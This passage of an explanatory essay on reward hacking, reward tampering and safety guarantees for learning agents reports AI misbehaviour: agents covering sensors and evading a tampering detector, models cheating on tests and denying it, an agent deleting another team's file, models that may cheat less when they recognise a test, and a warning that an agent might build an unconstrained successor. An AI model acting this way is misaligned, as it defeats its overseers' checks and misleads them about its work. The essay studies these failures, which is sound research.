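| Cleaning | 1 | $1+\tfrac12\times5=3.5$ |
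| Covering the sensor | $0+5=5$ | $0+\tfrac12\times5=2.5$ |

With independent questions, tampering raises both averages equally, and cleaning keeps its lead of 1.

The proof for policy gradients, a standard training method, generalises this example. Write $k$ for the action in the question, $\delta(s,k)$ for the true approval and $c$ for the amount that tampering adds. The method changes the policy in the direction $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$, which makes $k$ more likely, in proportion to the score. Because $c$ is independent of $k$, the average change is

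$$\mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb E[c]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

The last factor is zero, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so any changes in them cancel out. On average, training therefore changes the policy exactly as it would without tampering. Uesato and colleagues also prove that a version of Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, eventually learns the true differences in approval.

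These results require two causal links to be absent. The action the agent takes must not affect which action it asks about, which the designer can ensure by drawing the two separately. The question must also not affect how much tampering adds to the score, and this depends on the environment. Suppose covering the sensor adds 5 only to answers about covering. If the robot covers the sensor with probability $p$, those answers average $5p$, while answers about cleaning average 1. Cleaning then stays ahead only if $p$ is below 0.2. The researchers regard their assumption as too strong for many real settings, but suspect that the method may still work if actions that violate it are rare enough.

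The test used a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the feedback, and the agents could push the blocks. Each figure is an average over two training runs.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
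| Policy gradients with approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradients with decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came with the switch to approval for the current action. Those agents still tampered when they passed the blocks on their way to the apples, but they didn't seek the blocks out. The tampering detector had worked well on an agent that wasn't trained against it, but an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true reward, so the experiment didn't test whether people could give such scores accurately.

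Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed the short-sighted part of this design in *MONA*. An agent trained with MONA considers only its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. They prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. In one test, the agent is supposed to score with one block, but it can obstruct a camera and then score twice. The agent learned to do this under ordinary training but not under MONA.

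MONA doesn't prevent hacks that are rewarded immediately. Covering the sensor gives the cleaning robot a reward of 1 on the same step, compared with 0.8 for cleaning, so the overseer's judgement has to make up the difference. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. It also won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good, which is one reason Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems.

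### Forecasters who can affect the event

Forecasting has a well-known proof that honesty is optimal, and it too depends on what the agent can influence. Let $x$ be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster reports a probability $p$ and receives the quadratic score $1-(x-p)^2$. If the event's true probability is $q$, the expected score is

$$1-q(1-p)^2-(1-q)p^2=1-q(1-q)-(p-q)^2 .$$

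Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when $p=q$, so the honest report is the unique best one for every $q$. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on such rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, and McCarthy stated in 1956 that the forecaster must not be able to influence the event.

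Suppose a project has a 0.6 probability of finishing on time. A forecaster who reports this honestly expects a score of $1-0.6\times0.4=0.76$. If she can raise the probability to 0.9 and report that instead, she expects 0.91. She also expects 0.91 if she lowers it to 0.1 and reports that, and she scores 1 if she can make sure the project fails. The rule therefore rewards her for making the outcome predictable, even by sabotaging the project, although her reports are honest in every case.

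Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, characterise the proper scoring rules that never reward a forecaster for harming the client. For example, if the client adds a bonus of 1 whenever the project finishes on time, honesty is still optimal because the bonus doesn't depend on the report. The honest forecaster's expected score becomes $1-q(1-q)+q=1+q^2$, which rises with $q$, so sabotage can only lower it. The client has to know which outcome she prefers and correctly observe which one occurs, just as Carroll's principal needs a truthful record of output.

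Shi and colleagues prove that with $n$ forecasters, a mechanism that never rewards harmful actions may have to pay on the order of $n$ times as much as one without this protection. A likely reason is that if each of ten people could sabotage the project alone, each needs a bonus.

A forecast can change the event it predicts, as when a newspaper predicts a bank run. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) uses $f(p)$ for the event's probability after the forecaster announces $p$. A forecast $p$ is honest if it is a fixed point of $f$, meaning that $f(p)=p$.

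Suppose $f(p)=0.3+0.5p$. The only honest forecast is 0.6, with an expected score of 0.76. But substituting $q=f(p)$ into the formula gives an expected score of $0.7+0.1p$, which is highest at $p=1$. The forecaster therefore does best to announce that the event is certain, even though she knows its probability will then be only 0.8. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule fails in this way for some $f$, and that under mild conditions an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never honest.

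If the event has two possible outcomes and the designer knows a limit on the forecast's influence, she can choose a rule that makes the error as small as she likes. But the stakes must vary enormously between forecasts, so an expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 but only cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

When a forecast affects the outcome, more than one forecast can be honest. In one bank-run example, forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would each be accurate if announced. Their expected quadratic scores are 0.91, 0.76 and 0.91, so the forecaster avoids 60% but has no reason to prefer 10%, which makes a run unlikely, to 90%, which makes one likely.

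A designer can remove the incentive by changing how she trains the forecaster. She holds the event's probability fixed while she adjusts the forecast, then measures the new probability and repeats. Starting from a forecast of 1 in the earlier example, this gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and so on towards 0.6, the honest forecast. As with current-reward-function optimisation, the agent still affects the world, but the calculation that improves its behaviour ignores this effect. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* instead uses zero-sum scoring between forecasters, which removes their incentive to steer a client who chooses an action based on several forecasts.

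### Is tampering a separate kind of failure?

One view is that tampering is ordinary reward hacking in a larger state space. If the designer adds the cloth, the sensor and the reward program to the state, the observed reward becomes an ordinary proxy and covering the sensor an ordinary action. The one-step test from the known MDP then detects the problem. The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues takes this approach and treats badly specified rewards, sensor errors and deliberate tampering as one problem.

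The other view is that tampering needs its own remedies. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) counts tampering as a subset of reward hacking, but argues that it calls for agents that cannot control their reward signals, whereas most reward hacking calls for better rewards. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues adds that you can't tell from a standard MDP whether an agent is tampering, so someone has to specify which part of the world is the reward program and how its inputs should relate to the task. Even then the boundary is unclear, since the paper classes false sensor readings as a special case of exploiting a badly specified reward.

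The larger state space is better for checking a proof, because it includes tampering among the policies that the intended one must beat. Distinguishing tampering from a badly chosen reward is still useful when repairing a reward, because the two problems need different fixes. A new formula fixed the reward that encouraged the robot to dump its bin, but no formula based on the sensor's readings can make cleaning score higher than covering the sensor with the cloth. Preventing tampering doesn't fix a badly chosen reward, since a current-reward agent would still dump its bin under the original formula.

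## Why an optimal policy may not be the one training produces

A proof of dominance shows which policy has the highest value, but the robot gets its policy from a training algorithm that tries actions, records the rewards and gradually adjusts the policy. The fifth premise is that this process ends at an optimal policy. Often it doesn't, and how much that matters depends on whether the reward was sound and whether the robot later works in the conditions it trained in.

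### A sound reward whose optimum is never found

The robot that starts in the hall earns 1 in the kitchen, but it would earn 4.5 by going to the attic and cleaning there. Suppose its owner would prefer that too. An algorithm that changes one choice at a time, and keeps only changes that raise the total, will never find this policy, because reaching it takes two changes and neither raises the total alone. Random exploration may not help either. If a task takes ten steps with four possible actions at each, and only one sequence earns anything, a robot that acts at random succeeds about once in a million attempts.

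The proof is still correct in such a case, and the owner merely gets less than she could have. The bigger risk is that the designer blames the reward and replaces it with a flawed one. Potential-based shaping is safer because it can speed up learning without changing which policies are optimal.

### A flawed reward whose hack is never found

Under the robot's original reward, a loop of dumping and cleaning yielded more reward than the intended policy. Suppose the designer ends every training session as soon as the room is clean. The robot then never acts in a clean room, the only place where dumping can increase its total reward, so it learns to clean at once. Its training record looks exactly like that of a robot with a sound reward. If it keeps learning in a house where nothing ends the session, it may find the loop within minutes.

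A hack can also stay hidden because it is rare. If a robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stumbling on it in each session, it has about a 90% chance of missing it in 10,000 sessions but will almost certainly find it within a million. A short training run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a long one will also be free of it.

Some agents can find reward hacks but seldom look for them. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned two language models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, and tested them on 13 types of exploit that were not in the training data. Both models found about 35% of the exploits when prompted to look for them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Anyone who judged Qwen only by its ordinary work would therefore badly underestimate its ability to find exploits.

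### High scores in training, different behaviour afterwards

A policy can earn the maximum reward under a sound reward function and still pursue something else when conditions change. The standard demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

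In the training levels, heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end earn the same reward. Both policies are optimal there, so further training on those levels would not separate them. Only heading for the coin stays optimal in a wider class of levels. The researchers made the failure less common by moving the coin in some training levels, but this requires knowing which feature to vary.

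The CoinRun experiment still stands, and researchers have since studied how language models carry habits from training into new tasks. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, each task describes how the model's reward will be calculated and lists the commands it can use. When models were fine-tuned on hacks that do little harm, their hacking generalised beyond those hacks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Unlike the CoinRun agent, these models had already learned something undesirable in training, and the experiments show how far it generalised.

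### What learning algorithms do in auctions

Second-price auctions are a cleaner test of the fifth premise because honest bidding is provably dominant in them. If a learning algorithm fails to bid honestly there, a flaw in the proof can't be the reason.

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each. Two bidders each valued an item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each used Q-learning, keeping an estimate of how much every bid was worth, usually making the bid with the highest estimate, and sometimes trying another. In second-price auctions, the bidders learned to bid 0.95, the allowed bid closest to their true value. In first-price auctions, their average bid was only 0.24. Each bidder therefore earned about 0.38 per auction, instead of the 0.025 they would have earned if both had bid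 0.95, and the seller earned less.

Further simulations suggested that the two auction formats produce different results because of what the winner learns. Suppose both bidders offer 0.2 until one tries 0.8 and wins. In a second-price auction, the winner pays 0.2 however high its bid, so it has no incentive to lower the bid. In a first-price auction, it learns to bid 0.25, just enough to win. The other bidder then starts experimenting, and the two often settle on a low bid again. First-price auctions also became competitive when bidders could see the lowest bid that would have won and updated their estimates for every possible bid. Google began to give advertisers this information in 2019, when it switched its display auctions to the first-price format.

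Later studies found that the low first-price bids depend on the setting. In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023), a Q-learner bid much higher against a different kind of algorithm than against a copy of itself. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) found that when all bidders used simple Q-learning, the number of bidders affected revenue far more than the auction format did. Second-price auctions earned more than first-price auctions when the algorithms also took account of context, but less when the algorithms paced their spending.

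The success of learners in second-price auctions isn't general either. Kolumbus and Nisan (2022), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, studied repeated auctions in which each person tells a software agent what an item is worth to them and lets it bid. The agents minimise regret, so in the long run they do about as well as if they had made the best single bid every time. Contrary to the usual advice about the two formats, people can gain by lying to their own agents in second-price auctions, while telling them the truth is a dominant strategy in first-price auctions.

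Ties explain how this can happen. Suppose a painting is worth 10 to Ana and 8 to Ben, and Ana's agent has learned to bid more than 8. Any sensible bid by Ben's agent now loses and earns nothing, so training doesn't favour 8 over 2 or 5. If its bids average 5, Ana pays 5 on average instead of 8. But Ben can tell his agent that the painting is worth 12. His agent then outbids Ana's, whose bids start to vary in the same way. If those average 6, Ben gets a painting worth 8 to him for an average of 6.

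In a first-price auction, a low price can't last among such agents. If Ana's agent won with a bid of 5, Ben's could profit by bidding 6. In a second-price auction, Ana's agent can bid 9 and still pay 5, so Ben's agent has nothing to gain. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders had equal values, which probably helped them, because a bidder losing to a bid below 0.95 could profit by raising its own.

*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that a very small payment can change what an indifferent agent does. If players can pay one another, the bidder with the highest value can win every auction while the others each bid zero in return for a share of an arbitrarily small sum.

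Dominance only requires the honest bid to be at least as good as any other bid. That is enough for someone who can read the proof, but a learning algorithm can learn to prefer the honest bid only if the rewards differ in the situations it encounters. Learning is even harder when the other agents are learning too. As Garrido-Merchán points out, an agent in a game faces an ordinary MDP only while the other agents keep their policies fixed.

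### Making the dominant strategy obvious

People miss dominant strategies too, and Li proposed a remedy in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017). A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, compared with any alternative from the point where the two first diverge, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the alternative's best.

Honest bidding in a sealed second-price auction fails this test. If Ana values the painting at 10 and bids 10, her worst outcome is to lose and earn nothing. If she bids 13, her best outcome is to get the painting free because nobody else wants it, for a profit of 10. To see that 13 is no better, she has to hold her rivals' bids fixed and compare the two bids case by case.

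An ascending auction passes this test. Suppose the price has reached 7. Ana gets nothing if she quits, and at worst nothing if she plans to stay until the price reaches 10. Once the price is above 10, quitting gives her nothing and staying can't give her more. She never has to think about what her rivals will do. In laboratory experiments, Li found that people played the dominant strategy more often in mechanisms of this kind than in equivalent ones where it wasn't obviously dominant.

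Not every mechanism with a dominant strategy can be redesigned to make that strategy obvious, but a reward designer can sometimes do so. In Nayebi's weighted reward for the one-round game, for example, the lowest reward for waiting for approval is higher than the highest reward for acting without it. A learning algorithm that has tried each option once therefore ranks them correctly, however the human behaved.

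Li's work concerns people, so applying it to learning algorithms is an inference, and it has a limit in longer games. Staying in the auction at a price of 7 is safe only if the bidder will quit at 10. An algorithm that hasn't yet learned when to quit may stay too long, lose money and wrongly learn to quit at 7.

### When one agent's discovery spreads

The chance that an agent finds a hack on its own poorly predicts what happens in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents solved programming problems from ImpossibleBench, each with one faulty test that an agent could pass only by breaking its instructions. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the faulty test.

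In the main team experiment, groups of 4 or 16 agents worked for three rounds and could read a record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round. An automatic check labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, in the first round | 33% |
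| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |

The first-round cheats came largely from one sentence in the team instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, and 30 of 68 cheated. In teams with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did. The sentence only describes the scoring rule and gives no hint about how to cheat, yet it made many agents act more like the maximisers that a proof of dominance assumes.

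An accepted cheat may have acted as permission for other agents to cheat, or shown them a method that worked, and there is evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were also told in a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label mattered. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

Even a low individual rate of cheating can start this process. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one will.

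The spread had limits. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating, though much less once the record contained an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one kind of task, so the results don't show how often such a chain starts in ordinary use.

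### What the December 2026 cheating rates measure

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most denied it when asked. On 6 December, Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat. The figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by an AI safety company.

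Gray Swan's reward hacking test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the company repeated each variant of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

| Model | Runs with cheating, averaged over scenarios |
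|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These differences don't show that honest work is dominant in the 25 scenarios. The models faced the same tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra could have taken the same shortcuts as Gemini 3.8 Flash. Since the models' rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%, the low rates must come from the models and not from how the tasks reward them. The differences are still large enough to matter to a company choosing an agent.

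The samples are also small. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Even a model that never cheated in 125 independent runs could have a true rate of about 2.4%. In heavy use, even a rate of 0.8% per run gives an 87% chance of at least one cheat in 256 independent runs.

Other tests give the same models different rates. Roth and colleagues' planted folder tempted Claude Opus 5 in 31% of the runs without a warning. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that a benchmark still under development put Fable 5.2 at about 10% and Opus 5.5 at about 30%. It also describes an experiment on a task with a deliberate temptation. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1,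 with rates of 57% and 53%. The author calls the results tentative. If they hold up, a model that recognises a test may cheat less there than in real use. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops models from learning them in training but doesn't stop them from recognising a test.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never used exploits on standard tasks used them more often on harder versions, where honest solutions were harder to find. In the same study, simple changes that made the environments harder to exploit cut the rate of exploits by 88% without reducing the models' success at the tasks. Removing a shortcut prevents any agent from taking it, including agents that nobody has tested.

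## Guarantees that restrict the agent instead of listing its options

A designer can remove only the shortcuts she knows about. To guard against the rest, she can try to keep the agent close to behaviour she already trusts. If people have cleaned a house thousands of times and seldom broken anything, a robot that does roughly what they did should seldom break anything either, whatever other actions are available to it. Some versions of this idea come with theorems that don't require a complete list of actions. They do require other premises, and the agent has to give up some of what it could achieve.

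### Picking at random from the best one per cent

Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* in 2015. The designer starts with a base distribution, such as how often people take each action in a given situation. The agent ranks these actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. If $q=1$, the agent imitates people, and as $q$ shrinks, it approaches the highest-scoring action that anyone would take.

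Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property behind the guarantee. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the base distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Cutting the distribution down to its top fraction multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most $1/q$. If $c(a)\ge0$ is a cost that the reward leaves out, then

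$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{\text{base cost}}{q}.$$

With a base cost of 0.001 and $q=0.01$, the expected cost is at most 0.1.

Suppose the designer has 1,000 recordings of people cleaning, and in one of them the person breaks a vase worth 1. The robot picks one of the ten highest-reward recordings at random and copies it. If the recording with the broken vase is among those ten, perhaps because that person was in a hurry, the robot breaks the vase one time in ten. A robot that always copied the highest-reward recording might break it every time. The designer needs to know that people do little damage on average, including kinds of damage she has never thought of, but she doesn't need to know that the vase exists.

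No rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected reward than the quantilizer. Such a rule can't choose any action $a$ with probability above $D(a)/q$, because the whole hidden cost might fall on that action and break the bound. The quantilizer gives the highest-reward actions as much probability as this limit allows.

The guarantee also requires that hidden effects never be beneficial. Suppose the reward is for speed. Half the people work fast and break things, for a hidden value of −10, and the other half work slowly and tidy up, for a hidden value of 10. The average hidden value is zero, but a quantilizer with $q=\tfrac12$ copies only the fast workers and loses 10. Carey proves that if the hidden value can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

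Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with misleading rewards. In the hopping task, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the ordinary learners on true reward in all three tasks, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to meet the theorem's conditions. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited number of recordings, so they only approximated the ones in the proof.

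According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by Taylor's research institute, MIRI, quantilizers also do poorly in repeated games. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, the better option earns 1 and the other earns 0, and people choose between them at random. People earn 5 on average. A robot that quantilizes each step separately with $q=\tfrac12$ always takes the better option and earns 10, but people follow that path only one time in 1,024. If the path ends in a disaster, the robot causes it every time. If the robot instead picks at random from the better half of all ten-step plans, the risk is at most 2 in 1,024, but it earns only about 6.2 on average.

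*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* handles longer tasks by treating the hidden cost as an unknown penalty in the reward function. This added structure allows an algorithm to find the best policy in polynomial time, so this isn't much harder than ordinary optimisation.

A quantilizer could in principle build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI answers that people seldom do this, so it is unlikely under the base distribution. A quantilizer also never takes an action that has zero probability in the base distribution, even if the action would be a harmless and useful invention.

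### Staying close to a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but they replace unhackability with a correlation between the proxy and the true reward under a base policy. The question is how far an agent can move from that policy before the correlation stops protecting the designer.

Let $r$ be the correlation, and measure each reward in standard deviations under the base policy. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu_0$ be the same for the base policy. The chi-squared divergence measures how different these shares are:

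$$\chi^2=\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1\right].$$

If the new policy spends all its time on things that the base policy does, but does each of them twice as often, $\chi^2$ is 1. If it does something that the base policy never does, $\chi^2$ is infinite. The theorem states that

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The bound holds because the proxy can be written as $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an error that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. A new policy can seek out situations where the error is high, but the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits its average error to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Subtracting $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times this maximum from the average proxy reward and dividing by $r$ gives the bound.

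With $r=0.8$ and $\chi^2=1$, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least $(0.9-0.6)/0.8=0.375$. With $\chi^2=4$, the same proxy gain is compatible with a true loss of 0.375. The designer therefore trains the agent on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

Developers of chatbots already penalise departures from a base model, but they usually compare the probabilities of actions. This is equivalent to comparing visits for a single reply, but not for longer tasks, where small changes in action can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a controller that doses insulin for diabetic patients, with a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time differs little from the base policy in any one action, but it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove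 that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a guarantee like theirs.

The usual penalty also uses a different measure, KL divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies. If the agent does something 1,000 times as often as the base policy, the logarithm is about 7, while the chi-squared measure uses nearly the full 1,000.

The experiments used five tasks. The table shows true reward, with the traffic and insulin figures in thousands. For the chatbot, a larger reward model served as the true reward.

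| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

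Training on the proxy alone was disastrous in every task. In the traffic task, for example, self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps to speed up highway traffic. Training with the penalty on visits beat the base policy in every task. In the tomato task it even beat training on the true reward, which suggests that the agent trained on the true reward hadn't found the optimum.

These results are for the best penalty strength, though, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose a strength that way. The theorem gives a formula for a recommended strength, but the formula depends on $r$, which she also can't calculate without the true reward. She has to assume a value for $r$ or estimate it from cases that people have judged.

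The restriction can limit how much the agent improves. In the pandemic task, training on the true reward improved on the base policy by 9.6, while the penalised agent improved on it by only 1.1. Good lockdown policies may have been too different from the base policy.

### Treating the reward as evidence

A designer can have the agent treat its reward as uncertain in unfamiliar situations, instead of limiting its behaviour directly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the robot to meet grass and dirt, so she makes dirt slightly better than grass. The robot then meets lava, which her reward doesn't cover.

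Their robot treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the settings she had in mind. In their model, the probability that she writes a given reward grows exponentially with the true value of the behaviour it produces in those settings. Since those settings contained no lava, a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one she wrote, so the robot can't tell which of the two she meant.

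This uncertainty doesn't change the robot's choice if the robot only maximises its average estimate of the reward. Suppose lava might be worth −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability, and crossing it saves steps worth 3. The lava is worth 0 on average, so the robot crosses. If the robot plans for the worst of the three cases, crossing is worth −7 and it goes around.

The researchers tested this in small grids where lava covered 5% of the ground. The robot mostly avoided the lava, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no information that lava was a kind of terrain. The method also helped when two sensors' readings had always matched in training but differed on lava. It worked less well when Alice's reward relied on a program that sorted each patch of ground into grass, dirt or target. The robot then had to find a simple weighting of its sensor readings that matched the resulting behaviour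 and estimate the uncertainty of that weighting.

Alice no longer has to list everything the robot might meet. But the robot must know which settings she had in mind, and its set of possible rewards must contain one close to the true reward. If the robot describes terrain only by its colour values, there may be no simple weighting of those values that matches what Alice wants. The robot also avoids good surprises, so it would walk around a pot of gold that Alice hadn't mentioned.

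### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) build a similar caution into an agent that learns about its environment from scratch. The true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could be as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number the designer chooses. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore believes its rewards could fall much further than they could rise.

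The agent also has one or more mentors, which can be people or trusted programs. It weighs many possible models of the world by how well they fit its experience, and calculates the highest value it can expect, on a scale where a steady reward of 1 is worth 1. If that value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. If the agent believes that it will receive $-L$ forever with probability $p$, its expected value is at most

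$$(1-p)-Lp=1-(L+1)\,p .$$

With $L=999$, a mentor takes over as soon as $p$ reaches 0.2%.

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent avoids new kinds of event because it has a universal prior, which includes every environment that a computer program can simulate and gives more weight to shorter programs. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened and that a short program can recognise from the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards. The prior includes a world that behaves exactly like the real one until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of $-L$ forever. Because $E$ has never happened, past experience is no evidence against this world, and its probability stays above a level that depends on the length of the program for $E$.

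If $K(E)$ is that length in bits and $C$ is a constant, the safety result is that whenever

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the agent's own optimising policy never triggers $E$ before a mentor does. If one action would trigger $E$ and another wouldn't, the agent takes a safer one. If every action looks too risky, a mentor takes over.

The designer doesn't have to describe or even think of $E$, since the theorem covers all sufficiently simple events at once. But the required $L$ doubles with each extra bit of $K(E)+C$, from about a million at 20 bits to about a billion at 30. "The camera goes dark" probably has a short description, but "the vase in the hall breaks" may need a long one if the robot can't see the vase, because the program would have to compute from the robot's movements what the robot had hit.

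Protection also weakens once an event has happened. To stop the optimising policy from causing a tenth occurrence of $E$, the designer needs an $L$ about 120 times as large as the one needed to prevent the first.

**What it can learn.** An agent that only avoided novelty might never discover a better way to work. At random times, this one lets a mentor take over for a while and learns from the results. The chance of starting such a period at step $t$ is $t^{-1/3}$, and the periods slowly get longer. With a discount factor of 0.9, mentors would be in charge for this purpose about 19% of the time around the millionth step and about 3% around the billionth. The safety rule adds only a limited number of further steps, on average at most

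$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac1{w},$$

where $w$ is the weight that the prior gives to the true environment.

The capability theorem states that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. The number of steps on which it falls short by more than a small amount grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the total number of steps.

That is a statement about the very long run. The theorem limits the sum of the squared shortfalls, which can't exceed $T$ anyway because no shortfall is larger than 1. With $L=999$, one term in the limit, $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$, is by itself larger than $T$ until about $2\times10^{20}$ steps have passed. Doubling $L$ to cover events with one more bit of description makes the wait about 64 times as long. The agent may learn much faster than the theorem guarantees.

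The theorems assume that the universal prior includes the true environment, which is a mild condition if the world is computable. But no computer can calculate with this prior exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen point to earlier work that protects against events a program can recognise quickly, though the resulting algorithm is still very slow. They hope that neural networks approximate the universal prior well enough to replace it. So far the agent is only theoretical, and they say that experiments will have to show whether the trade-off between safety and performance is acceptable.

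A mentor must be available whenever the agent needs one, and must never cause the disaster itself. It has to know a safe action, but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. Knowing a safe action can still be hard, because the mentor may take over in a situation that the agent or another mentor has created.

The agent doesn't distinguish good novelties from bad ones. If a result is simple to describe and no mentor could ever achieve it, the agent won't achieve it either. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using bolder mentors formally verified to be safe, but the verification would depend on a model of the world. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor might be unable to stop it.

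### Giving the agent a court of appeal

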